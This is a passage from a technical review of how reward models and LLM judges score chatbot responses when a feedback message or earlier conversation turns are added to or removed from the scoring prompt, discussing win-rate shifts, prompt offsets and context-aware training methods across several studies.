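Each stretch in the negative sets has four responses, two from the log and two that the researchers generated with GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Writer | What the writer had read |
|---|---|---|
| Original response, mᵢ | Chatbot in the log | The conversation up to the request uᵢ |
| Logged second response, mᵢ₊₁ | Chatbot in the log | The conversation up to the feedback message uᵢ₊₁ |
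| From-scratch response | GPT-4o-mini | uᵢ only |
| Feedback-informed response | GPT-4o-mini | uᵢ, mᵢ and uᵢ₊₁ |

For the from-scratch response in the plotting conversation, GPT-4o-mini would write a new script without seeing the complaint. For the feedback-informed response, it would read the old script and the complaint, then improve the script.

The from-scratch response is the baseline because GPT-4o-mini was a stronger model than the chatbots in the logs. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, was the chatbot in 54 percent of the LMSYS conversations, and the WildChat responses came from 2023 versions of GPT. A feedback-informed response could beat the original just because a better model wrote it. Comparing it with the from-scratch response removes that advantage, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both.

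It does not isolate the effect of the feedback message, because the feedback-informed writer had also read the original response. A weak first draft could mislead a writer even when the complaint is useful, for example if the writer patches a poor script instead of replacing it. Separating the two effects would require a writer that read the original response but not the feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used such a baseline in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a reply that disputes how Liu and colleagues interpreted their results.

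Another difference is that the chatbot in the log had the whole earlier conversation as context, whereas GPT-4o-mini had only uᵢ when it wrote from scratch. A four-turn stretch can start anywhere in a conversation, so uᵢ is not always the user's opening request. Among the feedback messages that the researchers labelled by hand, 63 of 106 in LMSYS and 135 of 165 in WildChat were the user's third message or a later one. For these, uᵢ is itself a follow-up, such as "now do it for last year", and may make little sense on its own. Liu and colleagues do not report how many stretches in the sets of 1,000 began partway through a conversation.

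### The two scoring prompts

The researchers scored each response twice, once with the request alone, RM({uᵢ, a}), and once with the request and the feedback message, RM({uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁, a}). Both scoring prompts leave out the original response, mᵢ, and everything before uᵢ, so they differ only in the feedback message. If the second prompt had also included mᵢ, nobody could tell whether mᵢ or uᵢ₊₁ had changed the result.

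However, the longer scoring prompt doesn't match what any of the writers had read, because both writers that had the feedback message had also read the response it was about. The shorter prompt, which contains only the request, is exactly what GPT-4o-mini had when it wrote from scratch. It therefore scores the from-scratch response on the task its writer was given, but neither prompt does this for the feedback-informed response.

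Some feedback messages add more to the request than others. A message such as "label the y-axis" makes the user's intent clearer, and any writer could have followed it from the start, but "that's wrong" adds no requirement, and without the original response the scoring prompt doesn't show what was wrong. The researchers report a single win rate for all negative feedback, so their results don't show whether specific complaints moved the scores more than vague ones.

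Liu and colleagues also do not state how they formatted two consecutive user messages. They may have passed the messages to the chat template as separate turns, in which case the reward model's input would show the user writing twice before getting a response. Or they may have joined them into one message, which in the plotting example would read like a single request for a chart with a labelled axis.

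The software would probably have accepted either layout. FsfairX derives from a Llama 3 model, and the template for the closely related Llama 3.1, which appears in the Hugging Face forum question *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*, doesn't check that user and assistant messages alternate. The example in sfairXC's documentation has strictly alternating roles, so it doesn't show how to format two user messages in a row. The two layouts produce different text and could produce different scores, so someone repeating the experiment might get somewhat different win rates from the same responses.

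### What happened to the win rates

The table shows the percentage of stretches on which response A scored higher than response B. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for the request alone, and the figure after it is for the request with the feedback message. The change in percentage points is in brackets.

| A against B | Whose writer had the feedback message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
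| Feedback-informed against from-scratch | A only | 19 → 48 (+29) | 9 → 44 (+35) |
| Feedback-informed against original | A only | 61 → 89 (+28) | 46 → 84 (+38) |
| Logged second against original | A only | 25 → 58 (+33) | 29 → 74 (+45) |
| Feedback-informed against logged second | Both | 81 → 81 (0) | 71 → 70 (−1) |
| From-scratch against original | Neither | 86 → 81 (−5) | 90 → 89 (−1) |

Adding the feedback message to the scoring prompt changed the win rate by 28 to 45 points when only one of the two writers had received the message, and by at most 5 points when both or neither had. All six large changes favoured the writer that had received it. This pattern is an interpretation of the two tables in Liu and colleagues' paper, which does not point it out. It holds in all ten comparisons, across both logs.

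The ten comparisons are not independent, because each log contributes four sets of responses that recur in different pairings. An unusual set of feedback-informed responses would therefore affect three rows. The effect of reading the feedback message also can't be separated from that of reading the original response, because every writer that had one also had the other. The feedback message is the more likely cause, since it is what the researchers added to the scoring prompt.

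The large changes are far outside sampling error. On WildChat, the logged second response's win rate rose from 29 to 74 percent, so the winner changed in at least 45 percent of the pairs, and in more if some pairs switched the other way.

The win rate can barely change even when verdicts on individual pairs do, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The feedback-informed response beat the logged second response on 81 percent of LMSYS stretches under both prompts, but up to 19 percent of the pairs could have switched in each direction. Counting the switches would require the scores for individual pairs.

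In three of the six comparisons with a large change, adding the message also reversed which method won overall. On both logs, the logged second response lost to the original when the scoring prompt contained only the request, but won when it also included the feedback message. GPT-4o-mini's greater strength does not affect this comparison, because both responses come from the same log. On WildChat, adding the message also raised the feedback-informed response's win rate against the original from 46 to 84 percent.

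When the scoring prompt contained only the request, GPT-4o-mini did better with less information. Given only the request, it beat the original response on 90 percent of the WildChat stretches and 86 percent of the LMSYS stretches. When it also had the original response and a message about what was wrong with it, it won on 46 and 61 percent, respectively. These results alone would suggest that reading the feedback made GPT-4o-mini's responses much worse.

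Adding the feedback message to the scoring prompt removes most of that difference. On LMSYS, the feedback-informed response beat the original 89 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the from-scratch response. On WildChat, the rates were 84 percent for the feedback-informed response and 89 percent for the from-scratch one. In direct comparisons, the feedback-informed response beat the from-scratch response 48 percent of the time on LMSYS, which is compatible with no difference, and 44 percent on WildChat, which is a small but clear loss.

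In the LMSYS results, the feedback-informed response beat the original more often than the from-scratch response did, but it did not beat the from-scratch response in direct comparison. This can happen because a win rate ignores the size of the margins. Suppose that over ten requests the feedback-informed response always scores 1 point more than the original, while the from-scratch response scores 3 points more on eight requests and 1 point less on the other two. The feedback-informed response then has a 100 percent win rate against the original, compared with 80 percent for the from-scratch response. But the from-scratch response beats the feedback-informed response on eight of the ten requests.

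Liu and colleagues first concluded from the direct comparisons that adding the content of the feedback doesn't help, then wrote in the published version of their paper that it doesn't always help. (They also went on to train other models on both kinds of response, with mixed results.) Their conclusion rests on the longer of the two scoring prompts, which gives the feedback the better chance of showing a benefit. The result is surprising because the model writing from scratch had not been given one of the two user messages in that prompt. The feedback may have been of little use, the original response may have been a poor starting point, or FsfairX may have given too little weight to fixing what the user had complained about.

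The changes in win rate between the two prompts are more reliable evidence than the win rates themselves. The responses are the same under both prompts, so if the reward model gave long responses the same bonus each time, the margin between any two responses would not change because of it. The bonus could still affect the win rates. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.06 between length and score in their reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But Liu and colleagues do not report how long the four kinds of response were, so the size of any length effect on the 48 and 44 percent figures is unknown.

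Adding the feedback message slightly helped the original response against the from-scratch response. On LMSYS, the from-scratch response's win rate fell from 86 to 81 percent. This drop is probably not chance, because even if as many pairs switched winners as the two percentages allow, its 95 percent interval would be 5 points plus or minus about 3.5. If the reward model had treated the message as evidence against the original response, the from-scratch response's win rate should have risen. But the scoring prompt doesn't show which response the user was complaining about, because the original response appears only as one of the two candidates.

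The random sets could have helped explain the large changes, but the researchers used them for only one comparison. When scored with the request alone, the from-scratch response beat the logged one on 88 percent of the random stretches in both logs. This is close to the 86 and 90 percent in the negative sets, so GPT-4o-mini's advantage was not specific to conversations in which the user went on to complain. The researchers did not generate feedback-informed responses for the random stretches or add the second user message when scoring them. If they had, and the win rates had changed just as much, the cause would have been that only one writer had read the later message, whatever it said. A much smaller change would have pointed to complaints in particular.

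The choice of scoring prompt can also affect which responses a model learns from. Jin and colleagues created training pairs by having a model rewrite WildChat responses in light of the user's next message, and discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. They used a different reward model and gave it a summary of the user's preferences as well as the conversation, but at the WildChat rates in the table, a similar filter would keep 84 percent of the feedback-informed responses if the scoring prompt included the feedback message and 46 percent if it included only the request.

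### Did the scores go up?

Liu and colleagues also drew a conclusion about the scores themselves. From the three comparisons that involve the feedback-informed response, they inferred that

RM({uᵢ, feedback-informed response}) ≤ RM({uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁, feedback-informed response}).

In words, the response scores at least as high when the scoring prompt includes the feedback message as when it does not. They took this as a sign that the response used the feedback. But their tables contain only win rates, which can rise even when the winning response's score falls.

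Here are some invented scores for a feedback-informed response, F, and a from-scratch response, S, on four requests:

| Request | F, request alone | S, request alone | F, with message | S, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart script | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Cover letter | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Travel plan | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Recipe | 0.3 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

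When the scoring prompt contains only the request, F wins only on the travel plan, so its win rate is 25 percent. With the feedback message added, F also wins on the chart script and the cover letter, and its win rate rises to 75 percent. All eight scores fall, however, and F wins more often only because S's average score drops by 2.0 while F's drops by 0.8.

If the longer prompt's offset were 3 points higher, all eight scores would have risen instead, with the same winners. The same win rates can therefore occur whether scores rise or fall.

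The WildChat results show the same problem in real data. When the researchers added the feedback message, the feedback-informed response's win rate rose by 38 points against the original and by 35 points against the from-scratch response, but fell by 1 point against the logged second response. All three comparisons use the same 1,000 feedback-informed responses with the same scores, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that those scores rose. The changes differ because the opponents differ, and the logged second response is the only opponent whose writer had also read the feedback.

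Publishing the raw scores would show whether the inequality is true, but its meaning would still be uncertain. A higher score under the longer prompt could come from the prompt offset and have nothing to do with how the response used the feedback. A better measure compares the two changes:

[r(x′, F) − r(x, F)] − [r(x′, S) − r(x, S)],

where x is the request alone and x′ is the request with the feedback message. The prompt offsets cancel. In the example the result is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, which means that adding the message favoured F by 1.2 points on average. The expression is also equal to the change in F's margin over S.

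This quantity must be positive for each pair that switched from S to F, because F's margin went from negative to positive. So in at least 29 percent of the LMSYS pairs and 35 percent of the WildChat pairs, the feedback message raised the feedback-informed response's score relative to the from-scratch response's. This supports a weaker version of what Liu and colleagues inferred. Many of the feedback-informed responses fitted the user's later message better in some way than the from-scratch responses did, whether or not their own scores went up. The average size of the effect is unknown.

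## Leaving earlier turns out of the scoring prompt

Neither of Liu and colleagues' scoring prompts included the original response or anything before the request. To test how missing turns affect a comparison, a researcher can withhold them from the model that writes the response, to measure their effect on what it writes, or from the evaluator, to measure their effect on the score.

In a history ablation, an evaluator scores the same response again without some of the earlier turns. Suppose the user in the plotting conversation writes, "now do the same for costs". If the history is removed only from the reward model's prompt, the response is the same chart as before, and any change in its score comes from the evaluator. Removing the first script from the chatbot's prompt is a different experiment. The chatbot can't determine from its prompt what "the same" means, so it may produce a table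 instead of a chart. If its win rate falls, the fall measures how much the history helped the chatbot write its response.

Trimming a conversation to save memory often shortens both the writer's input and the evaluator's. A win rate from such a setup mixes the effects of the two changes, so they are easy to confuse.

### How far the scores move

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how leaving out earlier turns affects scoring, using 163 multi-turn conversations from the HelpSteer2 validation set. Each conversation has two rated responses to the user's last message. Seventeen evaluators scored the responses with the full history, with only the last user message, and with all the user's messages but none of the assistant's earlier ones. Fourteen evaluators were reward models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The other three were chat models acting as LLM judges, which rated helpfulness from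 1 to 5.

The table shows how far scores moved from their full-history values for eight of the seventeen evaluators. Each figure is the average absolute shift, in standard deviations of that evaluator's ordinary scores.

| Evaluator | Last user message only | Assistant turns omitted |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.82 | 0.58 |
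| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (LLM judge) | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With only the last user message, the shifts ran from 0.57 for the Tulu model to 1.08 for URM. With the assistant's turns omitted, they ran from 0.28 for the 70-billion-parameter judge to 1.40 for DPA. These effects are large compared with those of rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, which moved the scores of seven of these reward models by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations. Larger models were not always more stable. With the last message alone, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model moved by 1.07, while a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters moved by 0.61.

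For fifteen of the seventeen reward models, cutting everything except the last user message changed the scores more than cutting only the assistant's turns. This is unsurprising, because the first cut also removes the user's earlier messages. The exceptions were Tulu, where cutting only the assistant's turns changed the scores slightly more, and DPA, where it changed them twice as much. DPA uses its own fixed text layout for conversations instead of a chat template. Without the assistant's turns, several user messages follow one another, and this unusual layout may have affected DPA's scores as much as the missing content did.

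### From shifted scores to changed winners

All these figures describe single scores, and part of each shift may come from the prompt offset, which can't change the winner. The published ablation results do not include how often the winner changed.

The average shift in scores is a poor guide to whether a judge's preference between two responses changes. If responses a and b both lose 1.0 when the history is removed, the average shift is 1.0, but the margin between them stays the same. If a loses 0.3 and b gains 0.3, the average shift is 0.3, but a's margin over b falls by 0.6. The 70-billion-parameter judge, with an average shift of 0.28, could therefore have reversed its ranking of more pairs than URM did with 1.08.

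The figures do set limits. Write Δa and Δb for the changes in the two scores. The margin changes by Δa − Δb, and

|Δa − Δb| ≤ |Δa| + |Δb|,

so the average change in the margin lies between zero and twice the average shift. For DPA with the assistant's turns omitted, that means anything from 0 to 2.8 standard deviations.

With the full history, 82 percent of the variance in DPA's scores on these conversations lay between conversations, leaving 18 percent between the two responses in the same conversation. The difference between two such responses' scores has twice that variance, so a typical margin is about √(2 × 0.18) = 0.6 standard deviations, assuming that the scores vary about as much on these conversations as on the data that set the unit. The average shift of 1.40 is more than twice that margin. If both responses in each pair shifted by the same amount, no winner changed, but if even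 half of the shift was specific to one response, a large share of the winners could have changed. The Nemotron model's winners were harder to change, because only 40 percent of its variance lay between conversations and its typical margin was about 1.1.

Another result in the same study suggests that both responses in a pair share part of the shift. All seventeen evaluators gave lower scores to responses in the longer half of the HelpSteer2 prompts, which consists largely of multi-turn conversations. The gap was 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations, whereas human ratings differed by only 0.06. A long history seems to go with lower scores for every response, whatever its quality, so removing it may raise the scores of both responses in a pair. But this result compares different conversations, so it can't show how much of the shift would cancel within any one pair.

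A change that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally doesn't affect win rates, but it can affect other uses of a reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski write that such a shift has no effect on choosing the best of several responses to one prompt or comparing two chatbots on the same prompts. It can affect the results of keeping the top-scoring 30 percent of responses across many prompts, or of accepting every response above a fixed score. A team that filters training data in either of these ways could end up with different data after leaving out earlier turns, even if no pairwise winner changed.

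### Taking history away from the writer

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote new replies to user messages from real conversations. Each model wrote one reply with the full history and others with reduced histories. The models were GPT-5.2 and three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The 350 conversations came from WildChat and a similar collection called ShareLM, and each had five to ten rounds, where a round is one user message and the reply to it.

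There were four reduced histories. The first kept only the previous exchange. The second kept all the user's messages but replaced each assistant turn with a placeholder saying that the assistant had responded. A system message told the model to treat each placeholder as a sign that the request had already been handled. The third replaced each assistant turn with a one-sentence summary. The fourth removed everything before the current message.

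The LLM judge, GPT-5, received the whole conversation, including the assistant's turns, and compared the full-history reply with a reduced-history one. It chose a winner or a tie for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 and on topic in 75.

| What the writer saw of the earlier turns | Models with comparable quality | Models comparable on topic |
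|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The previous exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Huang and colleagues used a lenient standard for "comparable." A reduced history qualified if the 95 percent intervals of the two win rates overlapped or came within 10 points of each other. For example, if full-history replies won 45 percent of the time and reduced-history replies won 30 percent, each plus or minus 3 points, the intervals would be 9 points apart, so the 15-point gap would count as comparable.

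Still, the summaries often did better than the full history, because the models writing the replies tend to rely too heavily on their own earlier ones. In one conversation, the user had asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later wrote, "use t-SNE instead". The model copied a UMAP setting from its earlier reply into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out. The researchers call this context pollution, and an LLM annotator found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, or 14 percent.

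The researchers also tested whether long histories cause pollution regardless of their content. For the three most common kinds of pollution, they replaced the assistant's earlier turns with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 reply again. The annotator had flagged all 96 of the original replies, and it found no pollution in the new ones. Because the researchers retested only flagged cases, some would probably have had no pollution on a second attempt even with the original history. Rerunning them with that history would show how many, but a fall from 96 to zero is hard to attribute to chance alone.

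Earlier turns can therefore make a model's response worse and still be needed to judge it. For example, having the UMAP code makes it easier to see that the t-SNE code contains a leftover from it.

### Taking it away from the judge as well

Huang and colleagues worried that the assistant's earlier replies might distract the judge too, so they repeated the comparisons with a judge that saw only the user's messages. The full-history judge had rated replies written without the assistant's turns modestly lower in quality than replies written with the full history. The new judge often rated the two about equally. The replies were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came from changing what the judge read.

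The win rates with a feedback message changed in a similar way. A writer that had read the message gained 28 to 45 points when the reward model read it too. In this comparison, the evaluator was an LLM judge, and a writer that had read the assistant's turns lost some of its advantage when the judge no longer read them. In both cases, having information that the other writer lacked helped more when the evaluator also had it.

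This result does not show which judge was right. The judge with less to read may have been less distracted, as the researchers hoped, or it may have missed faults caused by leaving out earlier turns. In one WildChat conversation, a user asks for references for a text and then writes, "The second one is not working." Without the assistant's turns, neither the model writing the reply nor the judge can identify the second reference, so the judge may give a high score to a confident reply about the wrong one. Human readers who see the whole conversation could determine which explanation is correct.

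A further variant shows a difference between reward models and LLM judges. In the earlier setups, the assistant's previous turns came from the logged conversations, so every model continued from the same history. In this variant, each model's own replies went back into its context. The full-history and reduced-history conversations therefore diverged, and the judge read each reply with the history of its own conversation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without their earlier replies than with them.

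A reward model could not make this comparison in the usual way, because each reply would have its own scoring prompt and the prompt offsets would not cancel. The LLM judge avoids this problem because it outputs a preference directly. It may still favor a reply because the conversation before it was better, so its verdicts are a less clear measure of the final reply.

### Which messages can do without the history

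Omitting earlier turns should matter little when the user's latest message doesn't depend on them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort every user message after the first into three kinds. The last two columns of the table give the likely consequences for an evaluator, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

| Kind of message | Share | Example | Evaluator sees the last user message only | Evaluator sees all user messages |
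|---|---|---|---|---|
| New request | 36.4% | "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film" | Has the whole task | Has the whole task |
| Follow-up with feedback | 30.5% | "Use Python instead of Java for the code example" | Doesn't know what the code should do | Knows the task but not the earlier code |
| Follow-up without feedback | 33.1% | "Reflect on your response" | Doesn't know what the message refers to | Often still doesn't know |

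For the 36.4 percent that are new requests, the last message alone should usually be enough to compare two responses. One exception is a conversation where the user asked at the start for every answer in French. For the other two kinds, an evaluator with only the last message often can't tell what the user wants, so it has to compare the responses on general grounds such as fluency and length.

The results for writers fit this division. With the assistant's turns omitted, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did about as well on new requests as with the full history. On follow-ups, Qwen3-4B's reduced-history replies won only about 40 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5.2's about 30 percent. A manual reading of 50 follow-ups on which the reduced history did better suggests why it still won that often. Many contained instructions so concrete, such as "Label the y-axis", that a model could start afresh from the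 user's messages.

The share of self-contained messages depends on which conversations are sampled and how "self-contained" is defined. Huang and colleagues kept only conversations of five to ten rounds that contained keywords from fields such as coding, finance and creative writing. Jin and colleagues classed 55 percent of later WildChat messages as new requests, but their category can include messages that depend on earlier turns, such as "Now one for costs", which asks for something new but makes no sense on its own.

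An average over all messages hides this difference. If 36.4 percent of the last messages in the HelpSteer2 conversations were self-contained and their scores did not change when the earlier turns were removed, scores on the remaining messages would have to shift by an average of 0.90 to 1.70 standard deviations to produce the overall averages of 0.57 to 1.08. The actual share of self-contained messages in HelpSteer2 may differ, and their scores probably shift as well.

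Sorting the messages into new requests and follow-ups would also help test an evaluator. For new requests, the win rate should be nearly the same with the full history as with the last message alone, because the earlier turns are mostly irrelevant. A large gap there would suggest that irrelevant text affects the evaluator's scores, whereas a gap on follow-ups would be desirable.

Predicting which individual messages need the history is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the judge would prefer the full-history reply, using the kind of message, the length of the history and numerical summaries of the text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of these cases it found with the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was only 0.61 out of 1. This may be partly because the judge's verdicts on close pairs are noisy.

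### Whether reward models use the history they have

Putting the history in the scoring prompt helps only if the reward model takes it into account. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then deleted more and more of the conversation before the response, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still picked the response people preferred.

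| Share of the context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50 percent | 71.9% |
| 90 percent | 68.5% |
| 97 percent | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was 22 points above chance with the full context, 18.5 points above with nine tenths of the context removed, and almost 12 points above with 97 percent removed. Much of its accuracy must therefore come from the response and the last few words before it. Dou and colleagues regard this as a shortcut the model learned in training. The shortcut is partly reasonable, since an abusive or incoherent reply is bad after almost any question.

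Unlike the Poolwise ablation, this experiment gives some information about how often the winner changed. Drops of 3.5 and 10.2 points mean that the winner changed in at least 3.5 and 10.2 percent of pairs. The true figures could be higher because changes in opposite directions offset each other. If they are close to these minimums, the large shifts in single scores that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found may mostly cancel within pairs. However, the two studies used different models and data, and deleting text from the start removes the user's latest message last.

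A second test changed the context instead of deleting it. The RPR dataset pairs the same two responses with two scenarios, chosen so that the first response is better in one and the second in the other. An evaluator that uses the context should switch its preference every time. The model that Dou and colleagues trained switched correctly for 19 percent of the samples. Both responses share a scoring prompt within each scenario, so a prompt offset cannot explain the failures on the rest.

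Prompt offsets do weaken their third kind of evidence, a pair of edited conversations. In the first, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on switching, and a reply about meal preparation scores 3.06. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact. The same reply no longer answers the question but still scores 2.91. They conclude that the model did not respond to the change, but the two scores come from different prompts and have no guaranteed common zero. A good reply to the new question might have scored 5, in which case the model would have penalized the mismatch. Scoring such a reply alongside the old one would have shown whether it did.

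In the other edited conversation, a user wants a laptop for office work, and the reply recommends three gaming machines. The reply scores 1.52 when the user's last request is for laptops "suitable for everyday office work" and 2.36 when it is only for "a few more laptops". Dou and colleagues call the higher score unreasonable because the user still says in an earlier turn that the laptop is for work. But the reply conflicts less openly with the second request, so it would make sense for its score to rise somewhat relative to those of better replies.

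They also examined the model's attention weights at the final token, whose hidden state produces the score. These weights determine how much each token contributes to that hidden state. The markers at the beginning of the input and between context and response received 60 to 89 percent of the attention, depending on the layer. The context received 5 to 22 percent and the response 6 to 20 percent, so the two received about the same in total, although the context received less per token when it was longer. The weights alone do not show that the model neglects the context in favour of the response. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they measure the effect on the model's choice.

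The training data is the likely cause. When GPT-4o marked which tenths of each long context in HH-RLHF were relevant to judging the responses, it most often marked those near the end. A model trained on such conversations can do well by concentrating on the last part.

This may also explain why a reward model's scores can depend little on early turns but strongly on a late one. When Liu and colleagues inserted a feedback message directly before the response, FsfairX changed its winner in at least 29 percent of LMSYS pairs. Deleting the first half of the context barely changed the accuracy of Dou and colleagues' model. The two models may differ in other ways, so a direct test would have to move the same message to different positions with one model.

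### Training for more attention to the context

Dou and colleagues propose a training method called AttnRM. A language model first marks the relevant segments of each context. The reward model then learns from a loss with two extra terms:

loss = −log σ(margin) − βZ + γJ.

Z is the final token's average attention to the relevant segments, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread across their tokens. The loss therefore falls when the model attends more to those segments without concentrating on one or two words. The weights β and γ were 0.5 and 0.2.

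On four sets of preference pairs unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.8 to 60.7 percent. The researchers also used both reward models to train chatbots, and GPT-4o compared their responses on 100 prompts per task. The chatbot trained with AttnRM won 62 comparisons and lost 29 on summarisation, where the quality of a response depends heavily on the text before it. It won 38 and lost 22 on helpfulness, and won 36 and lost 20 on harmlessness. The 16-point lead on harmlessness has a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 14 points.

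The gain in accuracy is small, and better use of the response, the context or both could explain it. The edited conversations offer a more direct comparison. When the question changed, AttnRM's score for the meal-preparation reply fell from 2.89 to 1.57, while the ordinary model's score fell by only 0.15. The doubt about offsets applies to both falls. A higher rate of correct switches on RPR would be more convincing.

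Li and colleagues blame the preference pairs, most of which are single-turn or differ only in the final turn. If the responses and the latest message are enough to identify the preferred response in most pairs, training does little to teach the model how earlier turns affect quality.

The proposed remedy, MUSIC, creates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. It takes the opening turns of an existing conversation and uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to write both the user's and the assistant's side for up to five more turns, in two branches. In one branch, the assistant answers normally. In the other, the assistant invents a similar but different request at each turn and answers that instead. If the user asks for a chart of monthly costs, the second branch might contain a well-made chart of monthly staff numbers. The invented requests are left out of the finished conversation, so the assistant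 appears to repeatedly misunderstand the user.

The researchers added 31,000 such pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained the MUSIC reward model on the combined set, starting from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They trained a second model on the ordinary pairs alone. Each reward model then chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn of a chatbot's three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations produced with the MUSIC model, and that model's advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, the MUSIC model's accuracy was 87.2 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the second model. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy was 82.5 percent compared with 78.6, while accuracy on ordinary chat was slightly lower, at 91.6 percent compared with 91.9.

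Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the extra training data, played the user in the test and judged the outcome, so part of the advantage may reflect its preferences. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of multi-turn differences from the effect of training on 31,000 more pairs. A third reward model, trained with the same number of extra pairs that differed only in the last turn, would have separated the two.

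MUSIC pairs also partly constrain the prompt offsets, because the two branches end with different histories. But a history ablation compares the same response after a short history and after a longer one, and MUSIC pairs never make that comparison because both branches grow by the same number of turns.

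## Why a change of context changes the winner

Adding a message to the scoring prompt changes the winner only if it moves one response's score more than the other's. This could happen in at least five ways, which can act together. The message may change the task. Perhaps only one writer read it before responding. A response may refer to something that the shorter prompt leaves out. The prompt's layout may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The message may also ask for the long, structured responses that reward models already tend to score highly. Researchers have measured parts of each mechanism, mostly in experiments with other aims, but it is still conjecture how much each one contributed to the shifts that Liu and colleagues found.

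### The message narrows down what the user wants

Some users who ask for a bar chart of monthly sales want a quick look at the figures, and others will show the chart to a board of directors. A labeller who compares two scripts and sees only the request has to guess which kind of user wrote it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input.

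When preferences depend on hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a labeller prefers a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, and a model that can give any response any score.

Suppose there are three scripts: a plain one, one with labelled axes, and a polished one with labels, a title and company colours. Users who want a quick look rank them plain, labelled, polished. Users preparing a presentation rank them labelled, polished, plain. Suppose also that 40 percent of the people who send the request are preparing a presentation, compared with 90 percent of those who go on to complain about a missing axis label.

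| Script | Borda count, request alone | Borda count, request and complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Labelled | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Polished | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The plain script beats the polished one when the context is the request alone, and loses to it when the complaint is included. Each result is right for the users in that context. In the first column, the labelled script ranks above the plain one even though 60 percent of users prefer the plain one. This is because every user prefers the labelled script to the polished one.

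Borda count also ignores how much each user cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The majority's mild preference decides the winner, so the students who need the information don't get it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. The response that wins when a request comes without context may therefore not be the one that would most help the people who send it.

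To detect hidden context, they trained models that output a distribution for each response instead of one score. In one version the output is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers a to b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More data doesn't shrink σ to zero if labellers disagree for reasons outside the text. The test used HH-RLHF, in which labellers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Models trained on one kind of pair attributed 89 percent (helpfulness) and 77 percent (harmlessness) of the variation in scores to the visible text. With both kinds mixed and the criterion hidden, the figure fell to 53 percent.

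A similar model could test whether feedback messages change the winner because they reveal the user's purpose. If so, the winner should change most often on requests where the spread was large before the message was added.

Requests that leave such gaps are common. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, and three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The study then gave evaluators invented follow-up questions with answers, such as whether a person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the added context reversed which of two chatbots came out ahead. The evaluators were people and LLM judges, so this is evidence that context changes the task, but not that reward models' scores reflect the change.

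Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate those two questions. Let z be a possible purpose, p(z | x) the probability that a user who writes x has that purpose, and Δ_z the true margin between two responses for such a user. The true margin for the request, Δ, is the average of Δ_z weighted by p(z | x). An evaluator has only estimates of these quantities, marked with a hat, and its error obeys

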